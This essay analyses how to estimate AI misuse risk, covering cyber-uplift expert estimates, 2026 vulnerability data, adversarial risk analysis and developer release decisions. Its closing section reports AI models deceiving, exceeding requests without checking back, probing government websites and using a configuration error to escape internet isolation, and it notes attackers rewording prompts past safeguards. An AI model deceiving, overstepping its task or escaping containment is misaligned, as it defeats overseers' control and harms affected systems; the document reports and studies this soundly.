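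However, the estimates rest on the strong assumptions that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the AI system and makes full use of it, and that defenders do nothing new in response. Murray and colleagues justify the assumption about access by noting that people can still get around the safeguards on leading models. If safeguards improved, an analyst could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets past them. Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Adding better defences to the formula would also be harder than it looks, since attackers may respond by changing their targets or methods.

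### What the nine scenarios produced

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated uplift for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Even one scenario was a lot of work, because it had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, each a "persona" of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. A human expert checked their estimates for implausible values.

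The estimates for "state of the art" AI are based on the systems available in October 2025. The best system on Cybench was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had completed 55 per cent of the tasks. The same model was used to simulate the experts, so their estimates partly concerned its own dangers. The best system on BountyBench was OpenAI's o3-high, running in the company's Codex coding tool, with 12.5 per cent. A second set of estimates covers a hypothetical AI system that can do every task in both benchmarks. It is probably a better guide to later models such as OpenAI's Astra, but the people and simulated experts who produced it were imagining systems that nobody had yet used.

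With the AI of October 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for amateur phishing rose the most, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write personal emails and gather information about victims. With the hypothetical stronger system, the estimates were significantly higher still. In the scenario about sabotaging large infrastructure sites, the simulated experts thought current AI gave little help with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to complete the benchmarks could probably carry them out.

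Murray and colleagues picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so the rise in estimated harm in seven of the nine can't be generalised to all cyberattacks. Surprisingly, estimated harm fell in the other two, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other reason was statistical. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even if they don't believe AI has made attacks less harmful. For example, suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but one in ten costs $20 million, so that the average is $2.9 million. A forecaster who leaves out the rare $20 million attacks will lower the average to $1 million.

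No single factor was responsible for most of the uplift. The factor that mattered most in one scenario could be unimportant in another, and the attackers' skill level made no consistent difference. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest source of change. The simulated experts' reasons for this were that more attempts would increase the risk of being caught and that criminals lacked the infrastructure to make them.

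Murray and colleagues paired some scenarios to see whether AI would let attackers move up to bigger victims. For ransomware it mostly did not, as the estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for infrastructure were mixed. The estimated number of attackers targeting large sites rose, but successful attacks on those sites increased less than successful attacks on small ones.

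### Disagreement about quantities

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of actors, attempts per actor and damage) than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert had not noticed the baseline.

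This disagreement comes from putting actors into the estimate. Three of the four factors are quantities, and errors in them multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27. The $20 million in the invented example could then be anything from about $740,000 to $540 million. A developer deciding whether to release a model could use that range to justify either choice.

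On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues think the simulated totals may be systematically too low, and eight of the nine scenarios depend on them.

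An analyst could try to avoid counting attackers by working only with probabilities. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows. But the probability of misuse becomes uninformative when there are many attackers. If 1,000 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, at least one attack is almost certain. With 10,000 groups it is still almost certain, but the expected number of attacks rises from 10 to 100. The probability may be all an analyst needs for a catastrophe that could happen only once, but the number of attacks matters a great deal for ransomware, which happens all the time.

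Leaving attackers out of a risk estimate wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Capability thresholds still depend on a guess about how many attackers there are, but outsiders can't see or challenge that guess. Murray and colleagues published their numbers partly so that other experts could identify exactly where they disagree. This seems to be the best argument for the method at present, and it holds even if the numbers are wrong.

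Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. Even comparisons need some care, because forgotten disasters helped push two of the nine estimates below the baseline.

### The flood of software flaws in 2026

The year after SaferAI published its estimates provided a rough test of how much attackers matter. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reported in mid-November that the bodies that number software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the figure, attributes most of the discoveries to researchers using AI. By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited only 1,363 of the flaws, or about 1.4 per cent (Cornelißen,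 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

If a shortage of usable flaws had been holding attackers back, doubling the supply should have roughly doubled the number they exploited and left the share exploited unchanged. If they already had more flaws than they had the time or motive to use, the number should have stayed the same and the share should have halved.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited, which VulnCheck describes as stable, was stable only within 2026. A stable share would fit a shortage of flaws, but VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025, and Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, puts it at 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023. If the share was about 1.9 per cent throughout 2025, attackers exploited roughly 900 of that year's 48,150 flaws. The 1,363 for 2026 would then be an increase of about half,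 with six weeks of the year left.

CyberScoop reported that attackers had exploited 1 per cent of the flaws published in 2025. VulnCheck's figure of 1.4 per cent is not directly comparable because it also counts older flaws that attackers have begun to use, so the difference between the two does not show that the share has gone up.

Other organisations found different amounts of growth. Cisco Talos found that recorded flaws had risen 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US cybersecurity agency's list of exploited flaws had risen 37 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly average therefore rose by about two-thirds, but Google's own figure for the increase is almost 100 per cent (Woollacott,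 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). These estimates put the rise in exploited flaws between about a third and 100 per cent, and in most of these counts it was slower than the rise in recorded flaws.

The best evidence that attackers limited how many flaws were exploited comes from the first half of 2026. Garrity found that attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, although far more flaws were available. This evidence is less convincing given VulnCheck's later figures of 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June and 1,363 by mid-November. Either the monthly pace more than doubled after June or the two totals cover different things. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from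 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

As AI found more flaws, attackers exploited more of them, which supports starting a risk analysis with capabilities. But attackers still ignored about 986 flaws in every 1,000, so a forecast based only on AI's ability to find flaws would probably have overestimated how much attackers would exploit them. This supports starting with actors, but the point is easy to exaggerate because attackers ignored nearly all flaws before AI too. A small share of flaws can also do a lot of damage, since one exploited flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of companies.

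Who found the flaws also matters, because researchers usually report a flaw so that someone can repair it, whereas a criminal would keep it secret and use it. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, Garrity confirmed that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributed 442 recorded flaws to Anthropic as of November, of which attackers had exploited two. These figures may be low as much because researchers report flaws for repair as because attackers have little interest in them. VulnCheck also sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it has a commercial interest in showing that most of the others can be repaired later.

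Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately does not calculate the share of recorded flaws that have been exploited. More organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which increases the number recorded even if the software and the attackers have not changed. Evidence of exploitation can also take months or years to appear, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

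None of these counts is one of SaferAI's four factors. A group that uses the same flaw against 500 companies adds one to the list of exploited flaws and 500 to the number of attempts. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to review a risk model if it predicts ten times as much damage but yearly losses don't change. To run that test, analysts would need yearly losses for each kind of attack, including losses that victims currently don't disclose.

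## Whether an attacker's choice can be treated as a random event

SaferAI's four-factor formula takes the number of attackers and their attempts as inputs, and experts estimate both much as an engineer estimates how often a pump will fail. This kind of probabilistic risk assessment works well for pumps because their failure rate depends on age, load and maintenance, and does not change if the engineer publishes it. The method also works for storms. A town can calculate how much flooding a sea wall will prevent, since building the wall does not make the next storm more likely to hit a town without one.

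Attackers may well choose an undefended target. They can also read engineering reports, test defences and wait for a better moment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American risk analysts argued for years about whether it made sense to assign a probability to an attacker's choice, as one would to a storm. The debate was mostly about bioterrorism, but the same problem arises with the misuse of AI.

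### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced the first in 2006. This assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The analysts used an event tree, a diagram that represents an attack as a series of branching points and gives each branch a probability. Some branching points were chance events and others were decisions by terrorists, but experts supplied probabilities for the decisions too.

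DHS asked the US National Academies to review the method. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical mistakes and needless complexity. Its more basic criticism was that the assessment represented terrorists' decisions purely as random variables, which suits natural disasters but not people who watch the defences and adjust. The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". One of the report's chapters, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, adds that the probabilities for terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage an attack might do. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

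The committee also proposed alternatives. In one, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and picks the most damaging attack still available, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever resources are in place.

DHS (2008) accepted most of the committee's conclusions, and had already acted on several, but it rejected the committee's grounds for setting the 2006 assessment aside. Its intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before they gave their probabilities, so DHS argued that those probabilities already took an intelligent enemy into account. A simpler decision analysis that DHS had run alongside the event tree confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. DHS also objected that the committee's models assumed terrorists would know which attack would do the most damage, when even the US government couldn't always predict this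 accurately after a decade of building models. A realistic model would need data on the damage that terrorists *expect*, which DHS said did not exist.

This is a good objection to models in which the attacker always finds the worst option. But it also counts against the department's own method, because analysts who don't know what terrorists expect from each attack will have trouble guessing which they'll choose.

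Ezell, Bennett and colleagues gave a fuller defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They were not neutral, since Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS. They argue that a probability only states how strongly someone believes something, so an analyst with any view about what terrorists might do can express that view as a probability. Analysts who don't use probabilities often use vague language instead. In a 1951 estimate, US intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them put the chance at 65%, much higher than the State Department had assumed. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

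Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating probabilities for a baseline of today's defences and terrorists, then estimating them again when the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and the conditional probabilities that engineers use. They also argue that no single model can cover all terrorism risk, and that the committee's decision trees and games have limits too.

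### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

The claim that there is no fundamental difference drew a reply from Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Brown had sat on the National Academies committee, so he had a stake in the argument too. Their target is a formula common in homeland security:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence of success

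Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist gets hold of the list. He avoids the top two because the authorities will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. His choice makes the ranking wrong, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening. A different terrorist might have no idea what will work and copy whatever the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right even if the experts had drawn it up at random. The same list could therefore be right or wrong depending on the rule the terrorist uses to decide, and the formula doesn't include that rule.

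Patience has a similar effect. A terrorist who waits until an attack is nearly certain to work will succeed more often than one who strikes at the first opportunity, even if both have the same weapons and face the same guards. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on the terrorist's character.

Keeping the ranking secret would prevent only some of these problems. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. He can carry out only one of two attacks, A and B, perhaps on two port cities. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. The attacker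 wants only to succeed, so he will choose whichever attack he thinks is more likely to work.

A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends spending everything on defending B. This is correct if he learns nothing more. Defending B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance, perhaps by a trial run, whether an attack on B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and attacks B. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and attacks A, where he succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only B still saves 540,000 expected lives, all of them in the cases where he attacks B. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 expected lives at B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 at A, or 576,000 altogether. Splitting is now the better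 defence, although the defender knows nothing new about either port.

The table gives the expected deaths that follow from these figures. In the last row, the attacker can test both attacks, and Brown and Cox assume he picks A if both would work.

| What the attacker can learn first | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender protects both lightly |
|---|---|---|
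| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A will work and whether B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The research has to be good enough to change which target the attacker chooses. If it could only move his estimate for B to 0.4 or 0.8, and his estimate for A to 0.25 or 0.35, he would attack B whatever he learned, and the conventional advice would still hold.

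Brown and Cox add that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat, because some will discover that nothing works and give up. They say the defender's risk is lowest in the case in the last row. The chance of an attempt is lowest there, falling from 100 per cent to 72 per cent. But every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 per cent to 72 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 60,000 to 144,000 even with the best available defence.

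Records of past attacks can mislead as well. In another invented example, 46 per cent of type A attacks have succeeded but only 11 per cent of type B, so A looks like the one to defend against. The attackers know that some of their people are much better trained than others:

| Attackers | Success rate for A | Success rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
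| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B succeeds more often than type A for both groups. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and both groups switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

In *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) objected to the article. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. They quote Ezell and Collins as saying that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox respond to the first point that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and to the second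 that a general claim is false if it fails in even one small case.

A single counterexample does show that the formula can recommend the wrong defence, but it can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. The formula can also handle the two ports if an analyst gives it better probabilities. An analyst who suspected that the attacker could test B would assign a probability of 0.6 to an attack on B, with certain success, and 0.4 to an attack on A, with a 0.3 chance of success. The formula would then favour splitting the defence. Brown and Cox themselves say that the problem is ignoring what the attacker may learn, not using experts' probabilities as such.

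The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* quotes other supporters of modelling the attacker's decisions, who also keep a role for probabilistic risk assessment in estimating attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. The difficult part is estimating the probability that an attacker will choose a particular attack. Ezell and colleagues would ask experts for this probability, while their critics want to derive it from the attacker's own situation.

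### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis derives the probability of an attacker's choice by modelling the attacker's decision, allowing for the analyst's uncertainty about what the attacker wants and believes. Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the steps in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* with an example in which the US government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists are deciding whether to hijack a plane. Neither side knows what the other will do.

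The analyst first draws the terrorists' problem as they might see it. They can hijack a plane or not. They are unsure whether marshals will be on board and whether the hijacking would succeed, and they attach some value to each outcome.

The analyst then assigns probabilities to whatever they don't know. Rios and Rios Insua suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the threat comes from a bold group and a 0.2 probability that it comes from a more cautious one. On an arbitrary scale, the bold group values a successful hijacking at between 50 and 100, a failed one at 0 and staying at home at between 0 and 50. It puts its chance of success below 50 per cent if there are marshals and above 50 per cent if there aren't. The cautious group may value success less and staying at home more, and it thinks there is about a 75 per cent chance of marshals.

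A computer then draws one value from each range and works out what terrorists with those aims and beliefs would do. It might draw a bold group that values success at 90 and staying at home at 20, thinks marshals are as likely to be present as not, and expects to succeed 30 per cent of the time with marshals and 70 per cent without. The group therefore puts its overall chance of success at 50 per cent, which makes hijacking worth 45. This is more than the value of staying at home, so it goes ahead. Another draw might produce a group that stays at home. Over 10,000 draws for each kind, the bold group chose to hijack 84 per cent of the time and the cautious one 39 per cent. Weighting these figures by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a 75 per cent chance of an attempt.

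Finally, the analyst uses that figure in the government's own decision. On a scale from 0 to 100, the government values no successful hijacking at 100 without marshals and 80 with them, and a successful hijacking at 10 without marshals and 0 with them. The government thinks an attempt would succeed 10 per cent of the time with marshals and 80 per cent without. The expected value is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without. Marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31 per cent. The prediction could therefore be badly wrong without changing the decision, and marshals would be worthwhile even if every terrorist group were the cautious kind.

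To estimate how likely the terrorists think marshals are, the analyst has to imagine how they see the government's decision, which depends on what they think the government expects of them, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop where the information runs out and treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely. If the recommendation depends on where they stopped, they don't consider the analysis adequate. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, note that people in experiments rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. They also allow for opponents who don't calculate at all. An analyst could give a one-third chance to each of three ways the opponent might decide and combine the predictions.

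### Compared with game theory and worst-case planning

Game theory also models both sides' decisions, but its standard form assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Terrorists and governments hide this information from each other. Another version of game theory allows for players who are unsure about one another, but it normally assumes that they start with the same probabilities and that everyone knows this.

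Adversarial risk analysis avoids the assumption because the analyst advises only one side, which also reduces the work. With five players, an analyst advising one of them needs a probability distribution for each of the other four. Game theory under uncertainty would need 20 distributions, according to *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019). Banks and colleagues show that the two methods recommend the same defence when the attacker sees the defence before choosing. In such cases, the methods differ mainly in how the analyst arrives at the inputs.

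Brown and Cox prefer robust optimisation, which doesn't require a single probability for each attack. The defender lists all the patterns of attack that fit what is known, finds the worst expected loss for each possible defence, and chooses the defence for which that loss is smallest. For the two ports, the worst expected loss is 342,000 deaths if the defender protects only B and 144,000 if the defender protects both, so the defender should split the defence.

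An adversarial risk analyst would first estimate how likely the attacker is to be able to test B. If the only possibilities are that he can test B or that he can learn nothing, splitting the defence is better when the chance of a test is above 62.5 per cent, and protecting only B is better when it is lower. Robust optimisation would split the defence even if that chance were 1 per cent, which would make expected deaths nearly twice as high as necessary. But a defender who wrongly thought a test unlikely would do better with robust optimisation. The choice between the two methods depends largely on how far the defender trusts the estimate.

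Adversarial risk analysis therefore still relies on guesses, possibly by the same experts, but they guess what attackers want and believe instead of what attackers will do. The advantage is that others can see each guess and dispute it. The analysis can't include a possibility that nobody has thought of, so Brown and Cox's point about unknown knowledge still applies.

*Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) analyses missile and rocket attacks on airliners using a model in which only the defender optimises. The attacker's choice is a probability that changes with the defence, because attackers may give up or switch weapons. The countermeasures were so expensive that doing without them was the best choice over a large range of assumptions.

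### Which AI risks this applies to

These arguments apply most directly to deliberate misuse. SaferAI's estimates are for a baseline in which defenders do nothing new, much as Ezell and colleagues recommend. The simulated experts sometimes reasoned about attackers' incentives, such as the risk of being caught, and DHS said its intelligence analysts did much the same. An adversarial risk analysis would turn that reasoning into an explicit model of what a criminal group earns, what it fears and how much it thinks AI would help, so that other experts could challenge each part.

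Such a model would also have to include the attacker's alternatives. The National Academies give the example of the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. In their account, terrorists checked in the bomb in Malta, where security was minimal, and nobody inspected the bag again in Frankfurt or London. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can likewise look for the AI model with the weakest safeguards. If one developer improves its safeguards, misuse of its model may fall much more than overall misuse does.

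Past behaviour is least helpful for attacks that AI has only just made possible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that cybersecurity frameworks mostly describe attackers by what they have already done. Such descriptions help after an incident, but a developer about to release a model has to think about people who haven't acted yet.

Treating attackers' choices as random is easier to defend for common crimes. An insurer can forecast burglaries without modelling any individual burglar, because thousands of separate decisions tend to average out. The forecast fails when something changes many of those decisions at once, as a much more capable AI model could.

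Publishing an evaluation can change the risks it ranks, making the ranking more or less accurate. If a developer reports that its model is unusually helpful for one kind of fraud, some readers may try that fraud. Potential victims may also improve their defences, and a forecast of heavy losses could then turn out wrong because people acted on it. How much this matters depends on who reads the evaluations, and Ezell and colleagues warn that it is next to impossible to know how far terrorists notice and respond to changes in defences.

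The National Academies suggest that it is worth hiding how well a defender can limit the damage from each attack if revealing this would change which attacks look worst, and that there is little point otherwise. By that test, a developer has more reason to withhold that its monitoring misses one particular kind of misuse than to withhold an overall score. However, secrecy also keeps the information from outside researchers and regulators who might get the gap fixed.

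Analysts can still use ordinary probabilities for plain malfunctions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. If a medical chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 10,000, publishing that rate won't make the chatbot err more often, and an analyst can multiply the rate by the number of questions to estimate the harm.

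A failure rate measured in a test can understate the risk from an attacker. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one in 1,000 harmful requests in a test. That may be a fair estimate of the risk from people who ask once and give up. But an attacker can keep rewording the request until one version works, then reuse that version and share it with others.

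## Taking apart a single decision by a developer

Developers are easier to study than attackers because there are few of them, they publish rules for their own conduct, and their staff talk to journalists. An analyst can therefore closely examine one decision, such as whether to release a new model, whereas someone studying criminals usually has to rely on estimates about a whole population.

### The parts of a release decision

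Decision analysis breaks a choice into parts and examines each one. For a release, the analyst needs to know who can approve or stop it, what the options are, what those people know, what they stand to gain or lose, when they have to decide, and whether they could reverse the choice later.

Formal powers are a good place to start. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. The advisers therefore can't stop a release by themselves, but governments sometimes can. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, says that in June 2026 the US government in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and got OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6.

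A developer usually has more options than releasing a model or withholding it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some models to selected partners first and slowed the release of others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An analysis that compares only full release with permanent withholding overstates what a developer would give up by being cautious.

The relevant information is what the decision-makers had at the time, including unpublished test results. Incentives can differ within one company. A delayed launch makes the person responsible for sales miss a target, while the person responsible for safety may be blamed if the model misbehaves after launch.

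Deadlines matter mainly because of what happens if nobody decides in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such default. When the company's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. With the opposite default, the same inconclusive evidence would let the activity continue until someone proved the alarm was real.

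A developer that runs a model on its own computers can reverse a release by withdrawing the model, but it can't undo harm that has already happened. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall them. A decision to withhold a model is much easier to reverse, though the developer loses sales in the meantime.

### What a test is worth

An analyst can put a number on the value of finding out more before deciding. Suppose that releasing a model is worth +10 if the model is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, on a scale that covers money and harm together. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, and withholding it is worth 0. The expected value of releasing it is

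0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

so a developer that knows nothing more should withhold it. Now suppose the developer can run a perfect test. Nine times in ten the model turns out to be safe, and the developer releases it and gains 10. Otherwise the developer withholds it and gets 0. The expected value is now 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The value of information is the expected value of what an actor will do with it, minus the expected value of what the actor would do without it. Here it is 9 − 0 = 9, so the developer should run the test if the money and delay it requires amount to a loss of less than 9.

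A developer that will release the model whatever the test shows can expect −11 with or without the test, so the test is worth nothing to that developer, however accurate. The test is also worth nothing to a developer so cautious that it would withhold the model even after a perfect result.

A developer between these extremes cares about the result but would bear only a tenth of the damage, because most of the victims would be strangers who never get compensation. Its expected value from releasing without a test is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so it releases. With the test, it would hold back the dangerous models and expect 9. The test is therefore worth only 2 to the developer, which would refuse to pay 3 for it. For everyone combined, however, the test raises the expected value from −11 to 9.

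| Who receives the result of a perfect test | Expected value for everyone without the test | With the test | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that takes all the damage into account | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A developer that releases every model | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| A developer that would bear a tenth of the damage | −11 | 9 | 20 |
| A regulator that can stop a developer from releasing every model, but only with proof of danger | −11 | 9 | 20 |

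The value of evidence about a model's capabilities therefore depends on who receives it. Much of the work on AI evaluations is meant to make the tests more accurate. In the second row of the table, a more accurate test would change nothing, but sending the result to the regulator in the last row would help a great deal.

A test's accuracy matters if the developer is willing to change its mind. Suppose a test wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models and misses 10 per cent of dangerous ones. A developer that releases only the models that pass can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = 6.1. If the test missed half of the dangerous models, the same policy would be worth 8.1 − 10 = −1.9, which is worse than withholding everything. A careful developer would then ignore the test, so the test would be worth nothing. With these figures, the test is useful only if it misses fewer than about 40 per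 cent of dangerous models. Anthropic's long biology trial gave ambiguous results and may have had this problem, if the company would have taken the same precautions without it.

This analysis depends on invented numbers, and the −200 for a dangerous release matters most. If it were −90, releasing and withholding would be equally good for a developer with no test. Real decision-makers rarely write such a figure down, so an outsider usually has to infer it from their choices.

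### Allison's three readings

The example treats the developer as one actor with one set of values, but real companies contain people who disagree and departments that follow old procedures without rethinking them. The political scientist Graham Allison described three ways to interpret an organisation's decision in a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis.

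On the rational actor reading, the organisation compares its options and picks the one that best serves its goals. On the routine reading, its action is the output of standard procedures, and leaders choose mostly among things the organisation already knows how to do. On the bargaining reading, the action results from a contest among people with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence, and may be something none of them wanted at the start.

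In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret, but its crews built the launch sites in the standard Soviet pattern and failed to camouflage them, so American analysts recognised them in aerial photographs. This is baffling as the plan of a single careful planner, but much less so if the crews built the sites as they always had at home. The American response fits the bargaining reading better. President Kennedy's advisers argued for days about whether to bomb the sites, and the naval blockade came out of that argument.

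Allison thought that analysts tend to adopt the rational actor reading without noticing. All three readings can be partly true of one decision, but the analyst looks for different evidence under each, such as the organisation's stakes, its rulebooks, or who was in the room.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI made two decisions that outsiders can partly reconstruct. On 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. It also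 showed high levels of deception and went beyond the original request without checking back.

The company had also stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The public heard about the pause several days after it began. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its AI agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

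A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a different explanation. It reported that the pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. If training stopped on 20 September, the disclosure on the 25th can't have caused the pause, though OpenAI may already have known about the incidents it disclosed. An analysis based on the first reports would probably have started from the wrong trigger.

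If we treat OpenAI as a rational actor, it compared what it would gain from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra with what it might lose. The gain may have been modest. The company was already selling Astra, and demand was so high that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The possible loss was large, because another incident would have followed the one on government websites and a July cyberattack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own AI. These facts are documented, but we are inferring that anyone at OpenAI weighed them this way. The inference is suspiciously easy to make, because if the company had released the model, an analyst could have explained that just as well by assuming that it cared more about revenue.

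A comparison with the original Astra is more informative. OpenAI had released that model less than four weeks earlier despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity, so a high capability rating was not enough to keep a model off the market. Jain's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its propensities, and safeguards designed to stop criminal customers are less help when the model itself exceeds its instructions. The capability thresholds alone would have given little reason to expect OpenAI to release one model and hold back the other.

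The routine reading is better documented, at least for the training pause. In its August paper, OpenAI described new requirements to isolate risky work from the internet and to gather stronger evidence throughout training of aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows the developer's intentions. A research model had broken through that kind of isolation and reached the internet. Pausing work was also becoming familiar to OpenAI. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it had paused the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. In September it said that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

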